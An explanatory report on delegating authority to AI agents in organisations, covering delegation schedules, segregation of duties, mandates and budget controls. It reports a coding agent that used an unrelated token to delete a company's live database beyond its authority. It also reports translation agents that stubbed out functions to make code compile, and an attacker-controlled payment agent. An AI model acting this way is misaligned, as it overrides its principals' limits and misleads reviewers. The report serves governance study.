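# Non-human agents with delegated authority in organisations: accountability and oversight

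## How organisations delegate to people and control systems

An AI agent is software built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. The agent plans steps towards a goal and acts through tools, such as a payment system or a database. Delegated authority is the right to decide or act for a person or organisation within stated limits, and that person or organisation can withdraw it. Companies and public bodies have recently begun to delegate authority to agents, letting them pay bills or change customer records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

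Delegating authority to a non-human agent raises the questions of whether an organisation should manage the agent like staff, like software, or in some other way, and who is accountable when it makes a mistake. Organisations already have established arrangements for managing staff and software, and most of the vocabulary for discussing agents comes from those arrangements.

### Schedules of delegation

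The board of a company or public body holds the power to act for it but cannot take every decision itself. It passes most of that power to a chief executive, who passes parts of it to directors, who pass smaller parts to managers. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work. A manager who lets a clerk approve invoices, rather than only sort them, has given the clerk authority as well as a task.

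Large organisations write these arrangements down in a schedule (or scheme) of delegation, which lists who may decide what, and up to how much money. A typical one is NHS Blood and Transplant's *Scheme of Delegation* (2025), from the British public body that manages blood and organ donation. Its board reserves some decisions for itself, among them the annual budget, serious litigation and the opening of any bank account. The chief executive exercises every power that the board has neither kept nor given to a committee, and decides which of those powers to pass on. For projects and capital spending, the limits before VAT are these:

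| Value of the spending | Who may approve it |
|---|---|
| Up to £50,000 | Assistant director |
| Up to £250,000 | Director |
| Up to £500,000 | Executive director |
| Up to £3 million | Investment committee |
| Up to £10 million | Chief executive, once the investment committee has endorsed it |
| Above £10 million | Board; the largest projects also need government approval |

Much of the control comes from the conditions attached to the financial limits. A manager's limit drops to zero for spending that no existing budget covers. Managers must count costs over the whole life of a contract or asset, so they cannot bring a five-year contract under a limit by counting only its first year. Officers are also expected not to use their powers where they judge that the matter is likely to cause public concern, whatever the sum.

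At NHS Blood and Transplant, the chief executive can take back any power delegated to an officer, and an absent officer's superior normally exercises that officer's powers. Other health bodies limit how far down power can be delegated. The schedule in Royal Devon University Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust's *Appendix 2 of Standing Financial Instructions* gives the lowest level at which each decision may be taken, and delegating below that level needs the chief executive's written approval. Schedules go out of date as people and departments move, so NHS Shetland's *Corporate Governance Handbook Updates* call for a review every year.

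Federal agencies in the United States follow *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), issued by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress. GAO tells managers to delegate only as much authority as the organisation's objectives require. Senior people may delegate duties to those below them, but they keep overall responsibility. For example, a finance director who lets a manager approve invoices must still ensure that the organisation pays its bills correctly.

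### Segregation of duties

A financial limit restricts the size of a decision but doesn't stop one person from controlling every step of a small one. Suppose a clerk can add suppliers, enter invoices, approve them, release the money and keep the books. The clerk invents a supplier, bills the company €900 for stationery each month, pays the invoice and records it as office costs. Every payment is within the limit, and nobody else checks any of them.

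Organisations use segregation of duties to prevent any one person from carrying a transaction through alone. For example, the person who raises a payment may not also approve it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) distinguishes between approving a transaction (authority), holding the money or goods (custody) and keeping the record (accounting). The European Union had a similar rule in Article 72 of its 2018 *Financial Regulation*, which made the duties of the authorising officer and the accounting officer "segregated and mutually exclusive". A 2024 recast has since replaced that regulation.

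The purchase order is a similar precaution. When a department wants to buy something, it issues a numbered order stating the supplier, the goods and the price. The accounts office compares the invoice with this order before paying. The comparison is useful because someone outside the accounts office created the order. A match would prove nothing if the same clerk had written both documents.

When duties are split, a person needs an accomplice to commit fraud, and a second person may notice an honest mistake. GAO accepts that splitting duties cannot rule out collusion. It also accepts that an office with too few staff may be unable to split the work, and in that case asks managers to design another check. In a small firm, for example, the owner might read through the bank statement each month.

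### Accountability

In everyday speech, people use "accountability" for almost anything good about the way an organisation runs. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow meaning. He was writing about the European Union, but his definition fits any organisation.

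On this account, accountability is a relationship between an actor (a person or an organisation) and a forum that can call the actor to account, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In practice, the actor usually gives information first, and the forum then probes it before reaching a verdict.

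Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, since some would count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens includes them because an actor who faces no possible consequences is merely supplying information. The possibility is enough, so a forum that hears a good explanation and does nothing has still held the actor to account. The consequences can also be informal or come from outside the forum. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

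Boards delegate authority to executives, who delegate it to managers, and each level explains its actions to the level above. A middle manager is therefore both the forum to which staff explain their actions and an actor who answers to the director.

Accountability is easily confused with several related ideas, including responsibility. For example, a clerk might pay the same €3,000 invoice twice. The clerk is responsible for paying the bill properly. Accountability begins when the accounts manager asks the clerk what happened. It continues when the finance director asks the manager, who never handled the invoice, to explain why no check caught the duplicate.

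Legal liability concerns who must bear the loss or penalty in law. It can exist without accountability, and accountability can exist without it. A company may have to pay for an error that no individual ever explains, and a manager may lose a promotion over an error that broke no law. Most Western countries accept that an organisation can itself be liable in civil, administrative and even criminal law. Bovens points out that this is convenient for courts, which can turn directly to the organisation without first establishing which official did what.

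Oversight means watching work with the power to question, correct or stop it. A supervisor who spots the second €3,000 payment in the queue and holds it back has exercised oversight before anyone has had to justify anything. Accountability comes mostly after the event, although people who expect to explain themselves tend to behave differently beforehand. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control, which also includes orders and financial incentives, and from transparency. A public body that publishes every payment it makes gives a forum information to examine, but accountability still requires a forum.

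### Two kinds of control

Organisations control people and systems by different means, and the GAO standards contain a fairly complete inventory of both.

For people, control starts with a role that sets out what the holder must do and may decide. Managers recruit someone competent to fill it, which GAO defines as having the relevant knowledge, skills and abilities. They train that person, supervise the work and appraise the results. When something goes wrong, they can respond with anything from an informal conversation to disciplinary action. GAO also asks managers to watch the pressure they create, because staff may cut corners to meet a year-end deadline. Organisations control contractors in a similar way. The organisation tells them its objectives, its standards of conduct and the limits of their role, and remains responsible for whether the controls over the outsourced work are effective.

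All this leaves many situations without written instructions. No job description covers what an accounts clerk should do when the total on an invoice is illegible. The organisation relies on the clerk to work it out, to ask if unsure, and to care about the consequences of a bad answer.

Control over systems starts with a specification, a written statement of what the software must do. Developers build to it, and testers check the result before anyone relies on it. Later modifications go through change control. Under the GAO standards, each one needs authorisation, documentation, testing and independent review, so that nobody can put an untested change into live use. Access rights determine who may read, create, edit or delete which records, and managers must update them promptly when an employee changes jobs or leaves. Segregation of duties applies to systems too, with different people designing,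 testing and installing them.

Conventional software behaves consistently. A payroll program that calculated tax correctly on Monday will do so on Tuesday, given the same inputs, unless somebody has altered it or something it depends on. Careful testing at the start and close attention to changes therefore address much of the risk. A program cannot be disciplined, so sanctions fall on the people who built or approved it.

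Software was already approving transactions before language models arrived. GAO lists automated approvals among its ordinary examples of control: software authorises lower-risk transactions without human intervention, managers update its rules when a programme changes, and people review whatever it flags. GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error. The 2025 edition covers AI briefly in its chapter on information technology. Where an organisation relies on AI to inform or execute decisions, managers should control the risks in the data the AI uses and in how it processes that data.

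### What an AI agent is

Researchers and regulators have not agreed on a definition of an agent. Staufer and colleagues, who catalogued 30 widely used products, looked for four properties rather than propose a new definition. A product had to work with little human involvement, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into smaller ones, use tools to change things in the world, and cope with incomplete instructions. To make these properties checkable, they required, among other things, that the product could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and could write to a computer as well as read from it. Thirteen of the 30 products were platforms for automating business work.

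The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the parts of an AI agent, starting with the model, which interprets inputs and produces the plan. Instructions in ordinary language set out the agent's role and constraints. Memory holds information from earlier work or outside sources. Tools connect the model to other systems, so that it can search a database or make a payment. Organisations usually add controls, such as access limits and human approvals, and keep a log of what the agent did.

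A loop turns the parts into an agent. The model receives the goal, the instructions and any information gathered so far, and produces a next step, such as a request to look up a purchase order. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result. The model uses that result to produce another step, so nobody writes the sequence in advance. The cycle continues until the task is complete or a control interrupts it.

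A plain chatbot may run on the same model as an agent, but it only produces an answer, and a person decides whether to act on it. Staufer and colleagues conclude that agents can cause harm directly, whereas chatbots often cause it when people act on what they produce.

A fixed script also acts, but it follows steps its programmer chose, while an agent's model chooses at least some of the steps itself. If a purchase order lists 5,000 sheets of paper and the invoice lists ten reams, a script that compares the two descriptions will report a mismatch unless its programmer added a rule that a ream holds 500 sheets. An agent's model can work out that the quantities agree without such a rule, but it can also make mistakes that no programmer wrote into it. IMDA observes that most agents in companies combine fixed rules with some freedom to choose.

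### The invoice agent

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A company's finance department uses an agent to handle supplier invoices, and the agent pays up to 400 a day. It may pay invoices of up to €5,000 without asking anyone if they match a purchase order. It must ask a person about any invoice that is for more than €5,000, has no purchase order or does not match the one it cites.

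The company is the agent's principal, the party on whose behalf it acts. The limits are part of the agent's mandate, the statement of what it may do, for whom, within what limits and until when. The mandate is separate from what the payment system technically allows. An invoice for €7,200 brings the agent to an approval point, a step at which it must wait for a person's decision. IMDA describes this kind of arrangement as one in which the agent operates and a human approves, and gives payments above a set amount as an example.

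An invoice for €3,200 arrives by email. The agent reads it, finds the purchase order, compares the supplier, goods and price, releases the payment and records what it did. The next invoice is for €4,100 and cites an order the agent cannot find, so it sends the case to a member of the finance staff with a note of what is missing.

The €5,000 limit applies to each invoice, not to the daily total. If all 400 of a day's invoices were at the limit and matched their orders, the agent could pay out €2 million that day without asking anyone.

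## What it means to delegate authority to an agent

A company that tells an agent to "deal with the supplier invoices" assigns it a task without defining its authority. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may agree a discount or pay a late bill from another account. Under bounded delegation, the principal states beforehand which actions the agent may take, under what conditions and until when.

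*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) builds a formal theory of agents in which delegation exists only where the principal has created a mandate by its own act. The mandate records the agent's goal, its limits, and how much risk the principal will tolerate. The principal must be able to revoke the mandate, which is a different power from switching the agent off. For example, a software vendor may be able to shut down an agent whose mandate came from one of the vendor's customers.

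*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on agent security, argues that a list of permitted tools is not enough. It says the principal should also state what evidence the agent needs before it acts and what review or means of reversal must be in place, and that the agent's authority should narrow as the evidence weakens. The invoice agent's mandate already works this way in a crude form. The purchase order is the evidence, and the agent may not pay an invoice on its own without one, even if the invoice is genuine.

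*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes the actions an agent is permitted to take as a "delegation envelope". An action falls inside the envelope if it passes four tests, which concern meaning, evidence, procedure and the institution's rules. For an invoice, the tests might be whether it is the kind of bill the company meant the agent to pay, whether an order supports it, whether the agent has compared the two, and whether company policy allows the payment. People approve these rules once, rather than each payment. The agent then acts alone inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it.

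A language model often cannot answer such tests with a clean yes or no. The paper therefore gives a second version, in which the agent may act only if

Pr(the action passes all four tests) ≥ α(R),

where R is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as R rises. A company might accept 95% certainty for a €50 bill and demand 99.5% for one of €4,900. The weak point is the probability itself. Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong, so an agent's own estimate is a poor basis for deciding when it may act alone.

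### Capability, permission, authority and autonomy

An agent's capability is what its model and tools enable it to do. Its permission is what the computer systems let it do. Its authority is what its principal has given it the right to do, and its autonomy is how far it chooses its steps without asking a person.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that neither capability nor an assigned role can create or expand authority. In its example, a research agent can write a valid order to a stockbroker but is prohibited from placing one. The paper counts an agent's credentials as part of its capability. It is more useful to treat the access they provide as a matter of permission, separate from capability, because different people usually control the two. A model's developer can improve an agent's capability overnight, but the company's administrators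 decide which systems will accept the agent's requests.

Each can change without the others. For example, if a new model enables the invoice agent to read handwritten invoices, its capability grows, but the payment system still accepts the same requests, the mandate has the same limits, and the agent stops to ask at the same points.

Suppose an administrator raises the limit on the agent's payment account from €5,000 to €50,000 during an upgrade. The agent's permission has grown, but its authority to pay without approval still ends at €5,000. If it pays a €7,200 invoice without asking, the payment will go through, but the agent will have exceeded its authority.

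An agent's authority can also change without any technical change. If its mandate to make payments runs until 31 December and nobody renews it, on 1 January the agent has the same model, login and way of working, but no right to pay anybody.

People confuse authority most often with autonomy. An agent's instructions might require it to check the order, then the delivery note, then the price. If the company removes this sequence and lets the model choose which of these records to consult and when, the agent gains autonomy, but it is authorised to pay exactly the same invoices as before. Ferreira makes a similar point about self-driving cars. Such a car may need no help on the road, but it acts under a mandate as long as its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

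If an agent has authority to do a task but lacks the technical permissions, work stalls and somebody complains. Permissions that exceed the agent's authority have no effect until it does something it can technically do but is not authorised to do. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) addresses this second case with an agent contracted for data analysis, which may not call payment services even if it can technically reach them.

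The instructions an agent follows can also differ from the mandate. Suppose the company sets a limit of €5,000 including VAT, but the person who writes the instructions applies it to the price before tax. An invoice for €4,900 plus 20% VAT comes to €5,880, and the agent pays it. Ferreira would call this an authority violation but not a constraint violation, because the agent followed its instructions. If the instructions are stricter than the mandate, there is no violation, but the agent keeps asking about invoices it could have paid. Ferreira counts that burden on the company as "agency loss".

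An instruction cannot widen an agent's mandate. If a member of the finance staff tells the agent to pay €8,000 at once, it still has no authority to make the payment alone unless the principal properly authorises a change to the mandate. Text inside an invoice, such as "urgent: pay today to the new account below", carries even less authority because it comes from someone with no authority over the agent. In Ferreira's scheme, the agent should treat such text as evidence, possibly of fraud.

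### Fitting the limits to the task

The definitions leave open how much authority an agent should have. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, approach that question by looking at the nature of the task. They define "intelligent delegation" as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. It requires clear roles, boundaries and intent, and some way of establishing trust between the parties. Under the GAO standards, however, senior people keep overall responsibility for whatever they delegate, so they cannot transfer it completely.

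The framework lists eleven characteristics of a task. Complexity, duration, cost, resource needs and constraints mostly affect who can do the work. The other six bear more directly on how much an agent should do alone:

| Property | What it measures | An example from invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | How serious a failure would be | A late stationery payment is a nuisance; a late electricity payment may be worse |
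| Reversibility | How far people can undo the effects | A regular supplier will probably refund an overpayment; a fraudster will not |
| Verifiability | How hard and costly it is to check the result | Comparing a price with an order is cheap; judging a consultant's advice is not |
| Uncertainty | How ambiguous the inputs or the chances of success are | A clear electronic invoice, or a blurred scan |
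| Contextuality | How much background the task needs, and how sensitive it is | A law firm's bill may reveal a confidential dispute |
| Subjectivity | How far success is a matter of preference | Whether a total is correct, or whether a new logo is good enough to pay for |

Tomašev and colleagues want stricter control over tasks whose effects nobody can undo, such as executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an email outside the organisation. They also want tasks delegated only if the results can be verified. If nobody can check a result precisely, the delegator should split the task until each part can be checked. The invoice agent could then confirm that a consultant's bill matches the agreed fee, while a manager confirms that the consultant did the work. Some tasks are so brief, certain and unimportant that elaborate delegation would take more effort than it saved.

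The framework gives no formula for turning these properties into a limit in euros, but it does show how little such a limit covers. The €5,000 threshold is a rough proxy for criticality. A €300 payment to a bank account that a fraudster supplied yesterday may be harder to recover than €4,000 sent to a supplier the organisation has used for ten years. A mandate that accounted for reversibility would require a person to review the €300 payment and let the agent make the €4,000 one without review.

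Limits may also depend on the agent's record. In what Tomašev and colleagues call graduated authority, an agent that has earned little trust faces caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, and these restrictions ease as its reputation improves. They recognise that an agent could build a good reputation by taking only easy tasks. A record of paying ten thousand stationery bills correctly is little evidence of how an agent will handle a disputed building contract.

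Delegating authority to an agent raises the question of how readily it should comply with instructions within its limits. Students of human organisations use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought or moral scrutiny. According to Tomašev and colleagues, safety training and standing instructions define this zone for present AI systems, and a model complies with any request that doesn't trigger a clear violation. They worry most about chains of agents. If each agent passes on a slightly mistaken request because nothing in it is forbidden, a small initial misunderstanding can cause harm further down the chain.

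Their remedy is "dynamic cognitive friction", which means that an agent should notice when a request is technically acceptable but odd enough in context to challenge or refer to a person. For example, an invoice for €4,800 might match its order but come from a supplier that changed its bank details the day before and now wants payment within the hour. The mandate allows the payment, but a good clerk would telephone the supplier. These checks also create work. If the agent queried even 5% of a full day's invoices, the finance staff would have 20 extra cases to look at, most of them probably harmless. An agent's doubts should only be a reason to do less than its mandate allows, never more.

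### Passing authority on

Agents can hand work to other agents, so a mandate needs a rule about how authority travels. Ferreira's rule is containment. Everything a sub-agent may do must lie within what its delegator granted, and authority may shrink along a delegation chain but cannot grow. Using ⊆ for "is contained in", the rule is:

authority of the sub-agent ⊆ what the delegator granted ⊆ authority of the delegator

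If the invoice agent gives a sub-agent the right to pay matched travel bills of up to €1,000, the sub-agent is not authorised to pay a €1,200 bill, although the invoice agent is. If the invoice agent tries to grant a limit of €6,000, the part above €5,000 has no effect, because €5,000 is the invoice agent's own limit. Ferreira's formula would let a delegator pass on everything it has, but Tomašev and colleagues require each agent to pass on only the access that the sub-task needs.

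A second rule covers an agent that acts at the request of a particular user. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, computes the scope at each step as the overlap between what the previous party could do and what the agent's own role allows, and requires the declared task to fit inside the result. With ∩ for "the overlap of":

authority to act ⊆ user's authority ∩ agent's mandate ∩ task

Suppose an office manager who may approve furniture purchases of up to €3,000 asks the invoice agent to pay this month's furniture bills. The agent may pay a matched furniture invoice for €2,500. A €4,000 furniture invoice is within the agent's mandate but beyond the manager's authority, so the agent must refer it to someone else. A stationery invoice for €200 is within both but is not part of the task. Without the overlap rule, the manager could use the agent to make payments she could not approve herself.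 Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into misusing its valid access.

In Muruaga, permitted resources and actions shrink to their overlap at each step, while forbidden combinations of actions accumulate, and no agent further down the chain can remove one. The segregation of duties that accountants apply to people fits this form well. The company can forbid the combination of adding a supplier and paying it, even where its rules would allow either action alone.

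A principal can also limit a grant of authority in other ways. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes delegation that holds only under certain conditions, until a given date, for a fixed number of successive re-delegations, or when several principals agree.

### Split invoices and copied agents

An agent can follow all these rules and still spend far more than anybody intended. Suppose a department needs €24,000 of furniture. A single invoice for that sum would go to a person, but the department orders in five batches and the supplier sends five invoices for €4,800 each. Each invoice matches its own order, so the agent pays them all and stays within its mandate. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, explains that checks on single transactions ignore cumulative spending, so a series of valid payments can breach the intended limit through repetition, splitting or timing.

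People also split purchases, which is one reason NHS Blood and Transplant counts costs over the whole life of a contract. However, a clerk may notice five invoices from the same supplier in one morning, but an agent that starts each invoice afresh keeps no record of the others.

A limit for each supplier fixes most of this. If the agent may pay one supplier at most €10,000 in any 30 days without asking, two of the five invoices go through, for €9,600, and the third goes to a person. A limit of €5,000 would stop the second, but the agent would ask more questions about suppliers that bill every week. The period should be rolling, because a limit that resets on the first of the month would allow one batch on 31 January and another on 1 February. *AESP* (2026), a design for payments by agents, uses rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals that include payments still in progress. It can also require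 a person to review the first payment that an agent makes under a particular set of limits.

How limits combine matters as much as their size. Under AESP, an agent with several policies may make any payment that at least one of them allows. A strict supplier limit in one policy therefore has no effect if a second policy allows all matched invoices under €5,000. The company would have to put the supplier limit in both policies for it to bind.

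A supplier limit also fails against a fraudster who trades under five names, so the agent's total daily spending needs a limit. If invoices normally total €300,000 a day, a limit of €400,000 leaves room for busy days and is far below the €2 million that the mandate otherwise allows.

If a company starts 50 copies of an agent to clear a backlog, and each copy has its own daily ceiling of €400,000, the combined ceiling is €20 million. A supplier limit of €10,000 likewise becomes €500,000. A containment rule, which stops a copy from having wider authority than the original, doesn't prevent this because no single copy exceeds the original's authority. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that two sub-agents can hold the same narrow scope when only enough budget remains for one of them to act. Every copy can keep the right to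 pay invoices under €5,000, but any budget it receives has to be taken from another holder.

Ye and Tan require that the combined budgets of sub-agents never exceed the parent agent's budget. They describe a case from late 2025 in which two of four research agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days and cost $47,000, and the system had no budget limit that could have stopped it. In *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, a parent that delegates work has the sub-agent's budget deducted from its own. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own budget by assigning a negative one to a sub-agent. The developers have since corrected this.

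Dividing €400,000 equally gives each copy €8,000, and a copy with a long queue may run out while another has money to spare. The copies could instead draw on one shared total, but then two copies might spend the same money. Suppose €5,000 of a supplier's limit remains and two copies check it at the same moment. Each sees enough for its €4,800 invoice and pays, so together they spend €9,600. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a company that sells payment controls, proposes that the system reserve the money before it authorises a payment, so that a second request is checked against only what remains.

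Even reservations can fail if the system releases them too early. Zhu and Wang describe two workers, each authorised to make one payment. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its own, but the reply is lost, so the controller treats A as failed and returns its allowance to the pool. B uses that allowance to make a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through. The system has now made three payments when only two were authorised. Zhu and Wang propose keeping the money reserved until there is proof of what happened, however long that takes. The drawback is that some of the budget may stay frozen, or be written off, after a fault.

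Limiting the number of actions is sometimes better than limiting their value. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent with four payments to make, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved an alternative recipient for each, in case one account is wrong, and allows at most one correction. The correct plan is to redirect the payment of 12. An attacker controls the agent, and the payment service cannot yet check which plan is current.

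A cap on the total value of redirected payments must be at least 12, or the agent could not carry out the correct plan. A cap of 12 also lets the attacker redirect all three payments of 4 and send the payment of 12 to its old recipient, so all 24 units go to the wrong recipients. If the control instead limits the agent to one redirected payment, the attacker can misdirect only the payment of 12 and one payment of 4, a total of 16. No control could do better without more information, because an agent that sends those payments looks exactly like one following another approved plan.

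The advantage of a limit on number over a limit on value depends on how uneven the payments are. With equal payments, the two limits perform identically. In the paper's tests on adapted data, a limit on number reduced the worst-case loss by about 10% to 17% compared with a limit on value, and by under 3% in a set of simpler cases.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published an account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab published one for Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

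The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it came across login details that did not match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. For that it needed a token, a string of characters that proves a request comes from an account holder. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it gave access to the whole Railway account.

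The agent deleted the volume with a single request, which Railway's system did not require it to confirm. Within nine seconds the live database was gone, and the backups in the same volume appeared to be gone too. A person deleting the volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but requests from programs took effect immediately.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, a report for Euronews, puts the outage at more than 30 hours. By Monday Crane could confirm that Railway had recovered the lost data.

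When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This "confession", which drew much press attention, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The model composed it afterwards, on request, and Tomašev and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasoning does not always match its internal state. The two companies' agreement is better evidence, because each had reason to blame the other. Both say that the agent found the token itself and that nobody had told it to delete anything.

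The agent stayed within its permission, if permission means what a system will technically allow. Abdelwahab says that the request was authenticated and that Railway's system processed it like any other. Nobody had ever given the agent that token, but this concerns its authority rather than its permission, because Railway's system could not detect whom PocketOS meant the token for.

The agent exceeded its authority. A delegate's authority comes from what the principal has granted, and PocketOS had granted nothing that covered its live database. The agent's task concerned staging, and the token was for managing domains. On a literal reading, no rule prohibited deleting a volume at Railway, because the rule that the agent quoted back to Crane forbids only destructive "git commands", and git is a program for tracking versions of code. But that would put the deletion within the agent's authority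 only if an agent could do whatever nobody had forbidden.

The case would have been harder to judge if the agent had guessed correctly and deleted only test data. Developers routinely delete test data, so a loosely worded mandate to fix staging might have covered it. Using a token meant for web domains would still have been a breach, though probably one that nobody noticed.

The two accounts differ over why the token had such broad permissions. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious. Yet the tokens he lists limit access by workspace, project or environment, not by type of action, so a token for managing the live site's domains, restricted to the live environment, might still have been able to delete the live database.

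Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. An agent that found a similar token today could send the same request, with no more authority than before, and Railway's system would accept it. PocketOS would then have two days to undo the deletion.

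## What changes in an organisation when agents decide and act

Suppose that four clerks in the example company each used to check and pay about 100 invoices a day, and the agent now pays most of them. The remaining staff handle the invoices it refers to them, set its limits and review its payments. The company's operating model (how it divides work, decisions, roles and controls) has changed, even if nobody planned it.

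Real organisations report similar changes. People direct work they used to do themselves, agents keep making decisions outside office hours, one person may run dozens of them, and departments disagree about who is in charge of them. As a result, a manager can have the right to decide everything but little control over what happens.

### From doing the work to directing it

One of the best-documented cases comes from software. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, the program he created for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rules out many common memory errors. The original had 535,496 lines, according to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). The translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising, and the computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner estimates that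 three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the old language should carry over to the new one, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each translation, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong, and another copy applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the translation but not the reasoning behind it. This resembles the segregation of duties in an accounts office, except that every copy ran on the same model and might miss the same errors.

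For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output for signs of trouble and changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. About two minutes into the main run, agents working on the same files began to interfere with one another's changes, so Sumner changed the instructions to forbid the commands that caused this. Later, agents told to make the code compile replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to explain their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

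Sumner still decided whether to accept the new version, relying largely on Bun's existing tests, which make over a million separate checks. The tests needed no translation because they were already in a third language. Before merging the code, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running. The new version still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most were in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

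Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a version of Claude that the company had not yet released. Few organisations have that access, or a task with such thorough tests.

People at Google DeepMind appear to stay more involved in the work. In October 2026 the news site Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure combines steering, such as telling an agent what to build, with contributing, such as rewriting half of the result, so it is compatible with a large shift from writing code to directing agents.

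Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. By late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was describing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. His remark, reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), came from an interview, not a measurement. Even in this account, scientists remain involved and the AI systems assist them.

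### Decisions at any hour

An agent can pay an invoice that arrives at two o'clock on a Sunday morning, and the supplier may have the money before anyone in the finance office is awake. People who used to approve each payment before it went out now review payments afterwards.

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, uses an agent to handle its employees' IT requests, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. The company sorts the requests by how serious a mistake would be, how easily people could reverse it and whether a person could realistically oversee the action. The agent resets passwords on its own, and Dayos audits those actions every two weeks. When a fix is only partly reversible, the agent proposes it and waits for a person's approval. It may not change anyone's permissions at all.

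Reviewing password resets every two weeks is reasonable, because a mistaken reset does little harm. If the invoice agent ran every day and people reviewed its payments only every two weeks, it could repeat the same mistake on up to 5,600 invoices before anyone noticed.

According to *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone*, an article from the payments news outlet PYMNTS, ServiceNow's agents resolve more than 90% of the company's own simplest IT problems without human intervention, 99% faster than before. ServiceNow sells software for handling such problems, so it has an interest in a high figure. A count of resolved requests also doesn't show how many employees came back the next day with the same problem.

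Speed is more useful for some tasks than for others. The consultancy Deloitte, which sells advice on reorganising companies around AI, recommends deciding which work should run faster and which should deliberately run slower, so that people can catch errors before they multiply. A company with 30 days to pay an invoice loses almost nothing by holding a night-time payment until the office opens. But an agent that answers customers or restarts a failed system is much less useful if it has to wait until morning.

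### One person and many agents

At the busiest point of the Bun translation, about 64 copies of Claude were working at once, in four groups of 16. No engineer could watch each of them individually. Sumner could direct that many copies only because other agents did most of the checking and because he could change the instructions for a whole group in one place.

The number of agents also grows because creating one requires no recruitment and sometimes no programmer. The cruise line Virgin Voyages (2026) announced in March that it had more than 1,500 active agents, up from 50 when it launched a partnership with Google Cloud in October 2025. An employee without a technical background developed its flagship agent, "Email Ellie", which helps write marketing messages in the company's style. Other agents help with group bookings, explain new fare policies to customer service staff, or answer employees'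 questions in imitation of the chief executive.

Most of the example agents in the announcement inform staff or help them draft something. Many of the 1,500 may therefore be closer to chatbots than to agents that act through tools, and may hold no delegated authority. Virgin Voyages also links its agents to record sales, but offers no comparison that separates their effect from that of prices, advertising or demand for cruises.

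Even so, the growth makes it harder for managers to keep track of agents. A company that hires 1,450 people in a few months has contracts, job descriptions and a payroll that record who they are. If employees can build their own agents, the company has to create an equivalent record deliberately. Otherwise an agent may still be running after the employee who built it has left.

### Formal and real authority

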